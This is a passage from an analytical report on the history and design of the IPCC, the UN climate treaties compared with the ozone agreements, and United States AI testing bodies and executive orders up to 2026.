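The advisory group was badly designed. It did not have to report to any government, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared its members to private consultants. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist in the group, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Another member got a grant from an American foundation for two workshops in late 1987, where participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that scientists were not qualified to decide how much warming society should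 tolerate. The group last met in 1990.

Tolba's letter had more lasting effects. American agencies discussed it in 1986 and disagreed on most points. The Department of Energy complained that the Villach report was not the work of government officials. It had also tried, with little success, to promote its own rival assessment at Villach. The White House thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty, but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

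The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy its official experts and the White House more time. It also gave supporters of a treaty a process that might lead to one. The WMO's executive council adopted the idea in mid-1987. (Agrawala dates the resolution to June, while Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, dates it to May.) On 25 March 1988, the WMO's secretary-general wrote to governments asking whether they wanted to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

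### The summer of 1988 came later

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. A few days later, about 300 people met in Toronto for a conference on the atmosphere sponsored by the Canadian government. They called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. *Creating the IPCC* (Weart 2013) describes this as the first time a group of prestigious scientists had asked governments for strict, specific targets.

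The WMO had asked for a panel a year before the Toronto conference and invited governments to join three months before it, so neither the conference nor Hansen's testimony can have prompted the decision to create one. This complicates Weart's account, in which the IPCC was a reaction to Toronto by governments that feared more strong statements from independent scientists. The public alarm probably still made governments take the new panel more seriously. About 30 countries sent delegates to its first meeting that November, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it soon afterwards.

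This is unusually good evidence for Kingdon's theory, because the written record shows that officials had agreed on the institution's main features before the policy window opened. The Toronto conference's own proposal, the 20 per cent cut, had no such preparation, and governments did not adopt it.

### Why governments wanted control

Agrawala attributes the panel's design mainly to the bargain among American agencies. Hughes's *Governments* summarises a less flattering explanation by the political scientist Peter Haas. He thinks scientists had pushed climate change up the political agenda faster than governments liked, and that governments created the IPCC to regain control of the scientists and the diplomacy.

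There is some direct evidence for Haas's view. Michael Oppenheimer, an American scientist who helped to organise the 1987 workshops, recounts in *How the IPCC Got Started* that William Nitze, a State Department official, sent him a letter about them. Nitze wrote that the activists' work had played a significant role in the American decision, and that one of the government's motives had been to stop them from controlling the policy agenda. But the letter came a few years after the events, and the main workshops took place after the WMO's resolution. Nitze may have been describing why American officials continued to support the panel, not why they first proposed it.

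American officials were also worried about Tolba. He had annoyed some of their Latin American allies during the ozone negotiations, and they did not want him to have as much control over work on climate change. This was one reason for making the WMO a joint sponsor.

Bolin, who became the panel's first chairman, stressed a different advantage of government membership. Many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and officials, and he thought a global report needed authors and delegates from around the world. This is a better explanation than the American bargain for why other governments wanted to join. Both explanations can be true, since governments could accept the design for different reasons.

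The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, warned of warming faster than any in the past 10,000 years and helped start the talks that produced the UN climate treaty of 1992. If the Reagan administration hoped the panel would delay action, it miscalculated. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired those talks, told Agrawala that the treaty would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC, because membership had taught officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee, so he was not a neutral judge, but he was well placed to see what had changed officials' minds.

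### How scientists and governments make a report

Each full assessment has three main parts, written by separate working groups. They cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and ways to reduce emissions. Each part goes through the same stages:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and international organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a committee of experts whom the governments elect, makes the selection.
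3. The authors review published research and write a draft. They do no new research for the panel.
4. Outside experts comment on the draft. The authors revise it, and then both experts and governments comment.
5. Government delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line and must all agree on the wording. They accept the much longer report behind it without editing every line.

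The panel had no formal rules for reviewers when it wrote its first report. It adopted some in 1993, partly because lobbyists for American fossil-fuel companies had begun to attack its work. About 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round of review for the 1995 report on the effects of climate change, with 20 to 60 reviewing each chapter. A scientific journal normally uses two or three reviewers per article.

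A large number of reviewers can be misleading. American industry groups submitted identical comments through individual experts, private organisations and the official US review, which made a minority opinion look more common than it was. Reviewers who agree with a passage rarely say so, and authors may weaken it to satisfy a few who object.

In the line-by-line sessions, delegates argue mostly about emphasis. Small island states want strong language about danger, while oil exporters want more about uncertainty and about gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries stress that rich countries caused most past emissions, and rich countries reply that most future emissions will come from developing ones. The meeting that approved the first report, in Sundsvall, Sweden, opened with children's choirs and ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other,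 according to a British diplomat.

The summaries are so cautious because a sentence that almost every government likes can still easily fail. If 100 governments attend and each has a one per cent chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because real governments coordinate their objections.

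In return, a government can't easily dismiss a finding that its own delegates have approved. The authors must also agree that the final wording is consistent with the science. Some of these sentences have been influential despite their cautious wording. In 1995, governments approved the statement that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and the chief American negotiator used it to argue for a binding agreement.

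Many of the 195 member governments that own the IPCC take little part in its meetings. Hughes reports that only about half regularly send anyone, and that about a quarter are active. She found that ten countries made 64 per cent of the interventions from the floor at a 2010 meeting in South Korea. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) counted 89 member countries at the October 2025 meeting in Lima.

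### The price of a life

The worst early dispute was over a chapter of the 1995 assessment that estimated the cost of climate change by valuing a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Economists often base such values on what people would pay to reduce a risk, which depends heavily on how much money they have.

In July 1995, the working group's report failed to win approval, which had never happened before. Governments approved a summary that autumn. Agrawala blames the July failure on rules that let authors ignore critical reviewers. The IPCC later appointed review editors to check how authors had dealt with comments.

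The delegates had good reason to object in this case, because the authors had included a controversial ethical judgement in what looked like a technical estimate. But people who dislike government control usually worry that politicians will distort the science, and a delegation can use the same power to delay a finding that is merely inconvenient. Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries, so that one or two governments could not block them. That would have been a sensible reform, but the panel has kept the consensus rule.

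### Why such a small organisation has lasted

The IPCC's formal design does poorly on the four checks for a durable institution. It is based on resolutions of its two parent organisations rather than a treaty of its own. It is funded by voluntary contributions to a trust fund, and it has no way to pressure a government that ignores its findings. But its function has survived many changes of government in the countries that support it.

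One reason is that the IPCC costs governments very little. Its fund normally spends several million Swiss francs a year, a small fraction of the budget of the American nuclear industry's inspection institute. The secretariat has about a dozen employees and uses offices at the WMO in Geneva. In 1997, the secretariat and all three working groups together had fewer than eight professional staff.

The IPCC does not pay its authors, so universities and research institutes bear most of the real cost. The 2007 assessment had about 450 lead authors. If we assume, for illustration, that each gave a tenth of their working time for four years, together they would have contributed 180 years of skilled labour. Many scientists were willing to do this because respected colleagues already had, and Agrawala thinks Bolin's appointment as chairman was important in attracting the first participants.

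Unlike the agencies that Peters and Hogwood described, the IPCC has few employees to defend it, and Agrawala thinks this made it easier to reform. But it has a powerful client in the climate treaty talks. Countries use its methods to count their emissions, and negotiators ask it for particular reports. The panel also plans its next assessment as it completes the current one, so governments rarely have to decide from scratch whether they still need it.

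The treaty negotiators it serves have often found the IPCC too slow, because full assessments come out only every five to seven years. In 1994, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, then chair of the treaty talks, accused the panel of a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome", saying it had helped to create the treaty process but would not feed it on time. The IPCC has since made more use of special reports, which take a year or two. It also began to produce technical papers, which take about six months because they use material that governments have already approved.

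Developing countries also gained a stake in the panel. In its early years, almost half of the fund's spending went on travel for their experts. In 1989, for example, the fund paid $254,000 for 85 trips. The number of countries from outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) at the panel's main meetings rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995. Many developing countries still lack the staff to comment on long drafts, and much of the research that the panel's authors review comes from rich countries.

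### The errors of 2007 and the reforms that followed

In November 2009, hackers published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in Britain, some of whom had worked on IPCC reports. Critics accused them of manipulating data. Official inquiries found no dishonesty but criticised the scientists' reluctance to share information.

Over the next few months, critics also found real errors in the panel's 2007 assessment. It said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early, and that 55 per cent of the Netherlands was below sea level, when the correct figure was 26 per cent. These mistakes did not affect the evidence that humans were warming the planet. But about 2,500 expert reviewers had worked on the assessment, and the errors were embarrassing for a body whose authority depended on careful checking.

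Rajendra Pachauri, the chairman, worsened the damage by attacking critics instead of promptly admitting the mistakes. The panel also had no proper press office and relied on its parent organisations to deal with journalists. In 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The reviewers praised the panel's work but found that it chose authors in an opaque way, communicated badly and had outgrown its management.

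Governments responded in 2011 by creating an executive committee to handle errors and other urgent problems between the main meetings, and by adopting a communications strategy. The reforms were modest and fairly quick, and later assessments regained much of the lost trust. The reforms did not change the consensus rule, which has caused the panel's present trouble.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

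Governments have argued for nearly three years about when to publish the three main parts of the seventh assessment. The 2015 Paris climate agreement requires a regular "global stocktake" of countries' progress, and the next one ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028.

Many rich countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three parts ready by then. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that have resisted. These countries say more time would improve the science and let more countries take part in the reviews.

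The workload is a genuine concern, since the panel chose the authors only in August 2025, though Saudi Arabia and Russia may also want to obstruct the work because they export a great deal of oil. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest people to review drafts, are asking for the faster schedule, which weakens the argument that delay is mainly for the benefit of poor countries.

The governments discussed four timetables in Addis Ababa in October 2026, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*:

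| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Reducing emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Even the fastest options would deliver only the first part before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. The other two parts could still inform the politicians at the summit. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports that delegates did not agree on any of the four options, making it the sixth meeting in a row to end without a timetable.

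The meeting also failed to agree on a budget, because some governments thought particular spending plans would favour one timetable over another. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an approved budget the secretariat could not spend the money it already had. Governments met online in early December to prevent a partial shutdown. Fewer than ten African countries managed to take part, according to a negotiator from Chad.

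On 4 December, the IPCC announced that governments had agreed on a budget for 2027 and that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called this announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading". The budget is only partial, and the panel's chairman, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise" (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting). Governments put off deciding the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three parts could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, so opponents of the faster schedule may already have blocked it.

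The United States has turned away from the panel it first proposed. In February 2025, the Trump administration kept American delegates from attending a panel meeting in China, and NASA ended its support for the staff of one working group. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the country would withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international organisations. The panel loses one of its largest historical donors. American scientists lose the chance to be nominated by their government, although other organisations can still nominate them.

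The deadlock began two years before the American withdrawal, so the withdrawal did not cause it. The withdrawal may have worsened the shortage of money that the panel's authors warned about in an open letter in November, as reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026). But in December the immediate danger was that governments would not authorise spending. A later president could probably rejoin easily, because membership is open to any country that belongs to the WMO or UNEP. Until then, the United States has no say over budgets, timetables and the wording of summaries, which the governments that oppose the faster schedule can still influence.

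## A climate treaty whose targets were to follow

Governments began to negotiate a climate treaty in February 1991, a few months after the IPCC's first report, and they had a recent success to copy. In 1985 they had agreed on the Vienna Convention, a general treaty to protect the ozone layer that did not limit any chemical, and two years later they added limits in the Montreal Protocol. Lawyers use the term "framework convention" for a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements. Oppenheimer recalls that the scientists at Villach had suggested one for the climate.

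### What governments agreed in 1992

The main dispute was over which of the two ozone treaties to copy. The European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted a promise to return carbon dioxide emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The American government wanted a general treaty like the Vienna Convention and rejected any targets or timetables, largely because of the expected cost to its economy. Its negotiator, Robert Reinstein, had worked on the Montreal Protocol, according to ADST's *Negotiating the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2015), an account from an American archive of diplomats' memories.

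A climate treaty without the largest emitter would have achieved little, so the other governments gave way. *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties* describes how negotiators from more than 150 countries looked for a text that most could support and avoided specific policies that might keep some out. They finished on 9 May 1992, in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and the treaty took effect in March 1994.

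Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits members to stabilise greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It leaves the level undefined and has no date. The practical duties are more modest:

- Every member counts its emissions and reports on them and on its plans.
- Industrialised countries aim to return to 1990 levels, but do not promise to.
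- They also help poorer countries to pay for their part.
- All members meet every year in a Conference of the Parties, or COP.

The treaty also told the first COP to review whether these commitments were adequate. This was how the targets were supposed to follow.

The US Senate approved the convention in October 1992, and the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify it. The U.S. Senate's *1992 Senate Ratification UNFCC Rio Treaty* (1992) records the debate, in which one senator said he had feared that a president might use the treaty to bind the country to targets. He voted for it because the Foreign Relations Committee had ruled this out. Any later agreement with binding limits would have to return to the Senate and win a two-thirds majority.

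### Kyoto's limits and how countries escaped them

The first COP met in Berlin in 1995 and decided that the treaty's commitments were inadequate. In the Berlin Mandate, governments agreed to negotiate numerical limits for industrialised countries and to ask nothing new of developing ones. In July 1997, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign any agreement that set such limits without also limiting developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

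American negotiators therefore went to Kyoto that December with conditions that the Berlin Mandate had already excluded. The size of the cuts was also undecided, and a draft that the UNFCCC circulated earlier that year still listed 5, 15 and 20 per cent in brackets as alternatives. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. It set limits of 8 per cent below 1990 levels for the European Community, 7 per cent below for the United States and 6 per cent below for Canada. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more.

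President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. It could take effect only once industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States had produced more than a third, so Russia's ratification became essential, and the protocol did not come into force until February 2005.

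Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its five-year limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell emission credits in the meantime. A country that had a limit of 500 million tonnes and emitted 600 million would lose 130 million tonnes from its next limit. But its government would also be negotiating that next limit, so it could try to offset the loss by asking for an extra 130 million tonnes, or avoid it by refusing any limit. Japan and Russia refused limits for the second period, though neither had exceeded its first.

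By 2009 Canada's emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, and put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

Igor Shishlov and two colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part for the whole period had complied, although nine had exceeded their emission limits and needed credits from elsewhere. Much of this was luck, since the collapse of Soviet-era industry had cut emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe before the Kyoto negotiations. More importantly, the protocol put no limit on the United States or on China, which became the largest emitter soon after the protocol took effect. Many of the senators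 of 1997 wanted a reason to do nothing, but they were right that a treaty without limits for China would miss most of the growth in emissions.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

Governments meant to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in December 2009. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, which asked countries to list their own pledges. Several governments excluded from the negotiation objected, and the conference "took note of" the accord but did not adopt it (Congressional Research Service, *A U.S.-centric Chronology*, 2010).

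The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a common aim of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own pledge. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress. They have no legal duty to meet their pledges, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

This design solved two of the old problems. Developing countries made pledges on much the same terms as rich ones for the first time, and President Obama could join without the Senate because the agreement contained no binding limits. In the final hours, the American delegation found the binding word "shall" in a sentence on rich countries' targets, and delegates had to change it to "should" before the conference could finish.

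### Emissions kept rising

The rounded figures below cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, which makes up about two thirds of all greenhouse gas emissions. The 2025 figure comes from Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026).

| Year | Stage of the treaty | Billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Base year for the convention and Kyoto | About 23 |
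| 2005 | Kyoto takes effect | About 30 |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | About 35 |
| 2025 | Ten years of self-chosen pledges | 38.4 |

Emissions have therefore risen by about two thirds since the base year. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which the convention was supposed to stabilise, was about 356 parts per million in 1992. It will reach 427.7 in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

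However, growth in total greenhouse gas emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *Opportunity has ‘been lost’ to meet 1.5C warming limit without ‘overshoot’* (2026). The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026. This probably does not mark the peak in emissions, because the conflict with Iran has reduced oil use and the forecast's margin of error includes a small rise.

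### Why the same design worked for ozone

The Montreal Protocol began with a 50 per cent cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely. Every country has joined the treaty, and use of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the planet by around 2040.

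| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| General treaty | 1985 | 1992 |
| Binding limits agreed | 1987 | 1997 |
| Binding limits in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| Who had to change | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Nearly everyone who produces or burns coal, oil and gas, and many farmers |
| Price of staying out | Members stop trading in the chemicals with non-members | None in the treaty |
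| Terms for poorer countries | Ten extra years, and a fund to cover the added cost | No limits under Kyoto; continual disputes about money |
| How members tighten the limits | A two-thirds vote, binding on everyone | Consensus, or a new treaty |

Better science does not explain the difference. British researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments agreed on the Vienna Convention. The discovery alarmed the public, but when governments met in Montreal, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole.

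The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), emphasises the trade penalties. A simple condition shows how they work. Let *c* be what a country pays to make the cuts, *b* what it gains from its own participation, and *t* the trade it would lose by staying out. It should join if

*b* + *t* > *c*

Suppose that joining a treaty costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of 4. The country stays out and hopes that others will solve the problem. If staying out would also cost it 8 in lost trade, joining becomes the better choice, because the benefit and the avoided loss add up to 12. The trade penalty grows as more countries join, since fewer trading partners remain outside. A fund also encourages countries to join by reducing the cost of joining. China and India held back from the Montreal Protocol until governments created its fund in 1990, and joined within two years.

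The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a different explanation in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He compares estimates of what each protocol would have meant for the United States:

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | About $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The CFC cuts would have paid for themselves in the United States even if no other country had made any, mostly by preventing skin cancer. No penalty was needed to persuade the Reagan administration. The Kyoto estimates probably leave out a lot of climate damage, but the estimated benefits would have to be 27 times larger to equal the costs. Agrawala also notes that both acting and doing nothing had much higher stakes for climate than for ozone.

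Sunstein's difference seems the more important of the two. Barrett's trade penalties help explain why almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol, but some country had to want the treaty enough to propose them, and the United States did because the cuts were cheap. The same penalties would be much harder to use for the climate, because almost every product takes energy to make, so a ban on trade with non-members would also hurt the countries that imposed it. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods, and developing countries have attacked the charge at the climate talks as an unfair trade measure.

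The substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the Montreal Protocol. Companies had no ready replacements for many uses in 1987, and they developed them faster once the limits guaranteed a market. Something similar may be happening with energy, though much later and without binding limits. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the increase in the world's energy demand.

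### Has the treaty outlived its purpose?

The convention's conferences of the parties (COPs) have become enormous, with more than 80,000 people at the one in Dubai in 2023. Yet that conference was the first to call for a move away from fossil fuels in general, 31 years after Rio. In November 2024, a group including the former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Christiana Figueres, who ran the convention's secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, wrote that the COPs were "no longer fit for purpose". The group wanted smaller, more frequent meetings and stricter rules about who could host, but did not propose abolishing the process.

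The treaty's defenders point to the fall in expected warming. In 2015, UNEP expected countries' first pledges to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. The estimate is now 2.6°C. Carbon Brief's *New country climate plans ‘barely move needle’ on expected warming* reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" role in this improvement. UNEP helped create the climate talks, so it isn't a neutral judge. Cheap solar panels would have cut emissions under any treaty, but they became cheap because of German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy, and governments had adopted some of those policies partly to meet climate goals. The treaty probably deserves some credit, though nobody knows how much.

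The convention's effect on courts is easier to trace. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut national emissions to at least 25 per cent below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges based the duty on human rights law, but they used the convention and decisions by the conferences of its parties to work out how much the country had to cut. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the cuts until after 2030. The court measured the law against the Paris temperature goal.

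The International Court of Justice went further in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign by Vanuatu. The judges concluded unanimously that countries have a legal duty to protect the climate. They treated limiting warming to 1.5°C as the main goal of the Paris Agreement and held that each government's pledge must reflect its "highest possible ambition". A country that breaks its duties may have to pay compensation. Part of the duty comes from customary international law, which also binds countries outside the treaties. The opinion is not binding, and no court can force a large emitter to obey it, but lawyers can cite it in national courts that can compel their own governments to act.

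The critics have the better case for the years up to 2015, when emissions grew quickly and Kyoto's targets did not cover most of the growth. The defenders have a better case for the years since, though they can claim only a slower increase. How one judges the convention as an institution depends on what it was originally meant to do. It has its own treaty, members' contributions and a permanent secretariat, and it has kept collecting reports and holding meetings through many changes of government. It has proved durable in that sense, even though it cannot compel its members to act, but it has never done what Article 2 requires.

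### The position in late 2026

In October 2026, UNEP reported that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming for at least some decades. About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. The cuts below are relative to 2025, and the last column is for a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

| By | If countries meet their pledges | Needed to return to 1.5°C |
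|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5–8% | 18% |
| 2035 | 11–15% | 45% |

Even if every government fulfils its pledges, emissions would fall by at most a third of the amount needed by 2035. Existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

The estimate of 2.6°C under the pledges is higher than the 2.3 to 2.5°C given a year earlier in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement probably explains part of the increase. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from a Dutch government research agency that worked on the UNEP report, warned that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the apparent progress and that new methods accounted for another 0.1°C.

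The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement, after running more than 50 hours late. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final draft because it did not mention fossil fuels, while Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed any call to phase them out, according to Gulf News' *COP31 climate talks end without major deal* (2026). Governments also disagreed about money for poorer countries. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the Europeans for threatening to walk out over the failure to mention fossil fuels, when many developing countries were ready to accept a text they disliked. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, but their account helps correct reports that blame only the oil exporters.

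Both sides could block the text because the COP decides by consensus. Its members have never adopted a rule on voting, partly because oil exporters objected to one in the 1990s, and they still work under draft rules. They also failed in Antalya to agree on how to improve decision-making. But the Dubai agreement on fossil fuels still stands, and delegates settled 36 other matters, including the future of a fund that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports.

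The United States sent no delegation for the second year in a row. It left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. A month later it gave notice that it was also leaving the 1992 convention, which no American administration had done before. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect.

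Leaving the convention matters more than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives travelled to Antalya to argue for a return. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, predicted that the country would need a Democratic president in 2029 to resume a leading role (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)). That president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 vote would still count as consent.

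## Government testing bodies and laws after the AI alarm of 2023

Climate negotiators could use the ozone agreements as a model. When the AI alarm began in early 2023, the closest thing to such a model was a draft law that the European Commission had published two years earlier.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. About two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

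On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. None of the three had signed the March letter, which would have meant supporting a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all AI labs, including their own.

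No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced a new AI company of his own. Unlike the biologists' moratorium of 1974, the letter asked commercial rivals to stop improving their main product, and nobody could verify or enforce a pause. The alarm came from what the new models could do and what experts thought later ones might do, not from a disaster.

President Biden responded on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency.

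### One American office under three names

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025–26 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A decision by the Commerce Department | The same | The same |
| Money | $10 million from Congress for 2024 | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | $10 million a year from Congress |
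| Leadership | One director for about a year | Two directors left within months in 2026 | The head of NIST, as acting director |
| Main tasks | Testing models and writing safety guidance | Testing for security risks, and assessing foreign models | Much the same |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Three more companies joined in May 2026 | Voluntary |

The office kept its testers when it was first renamed, in June 2025, though the word "safety" was dropped from its name. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the new centre in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* because it would still evaluate models and look for security flaws. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's current tasks, which concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such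 as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The office must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it combines promotion with oversight, a milder version of the mixture that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission.

The centre is very small. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion last year and set aside $10 million of it, about half of one per cent, for the centre, according to a letter from members of the House of Representatives, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure of $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years.

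The office has good people, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. It has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

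Companies can legally refuse to let the centre test their models. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major models before and after release. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without explanation.

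### From a compulsory report to a voluntary preview

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The testing office survived because the Commerce Department had set it up separately, but the revocation ended the requirement that companies report their largest training runs, which had been the only compulsory part of the federal response.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. This led Trump administration officials who had dismissed safety measures to begin reconsidering them, and under one plan the Pentagon would have tested models before any level of government used them (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). Trump backed away from one draft order (Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order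 drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026)), then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three main steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
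2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The government's 30 days come before the partners' turn, not directly before public release as news reports often suggest, so the public might wait longer. The order also states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence.

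The order leaves large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a developer could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find a problem. The order also does not explain how to choose a trusted partner, which Liu criticises in her proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. The order covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

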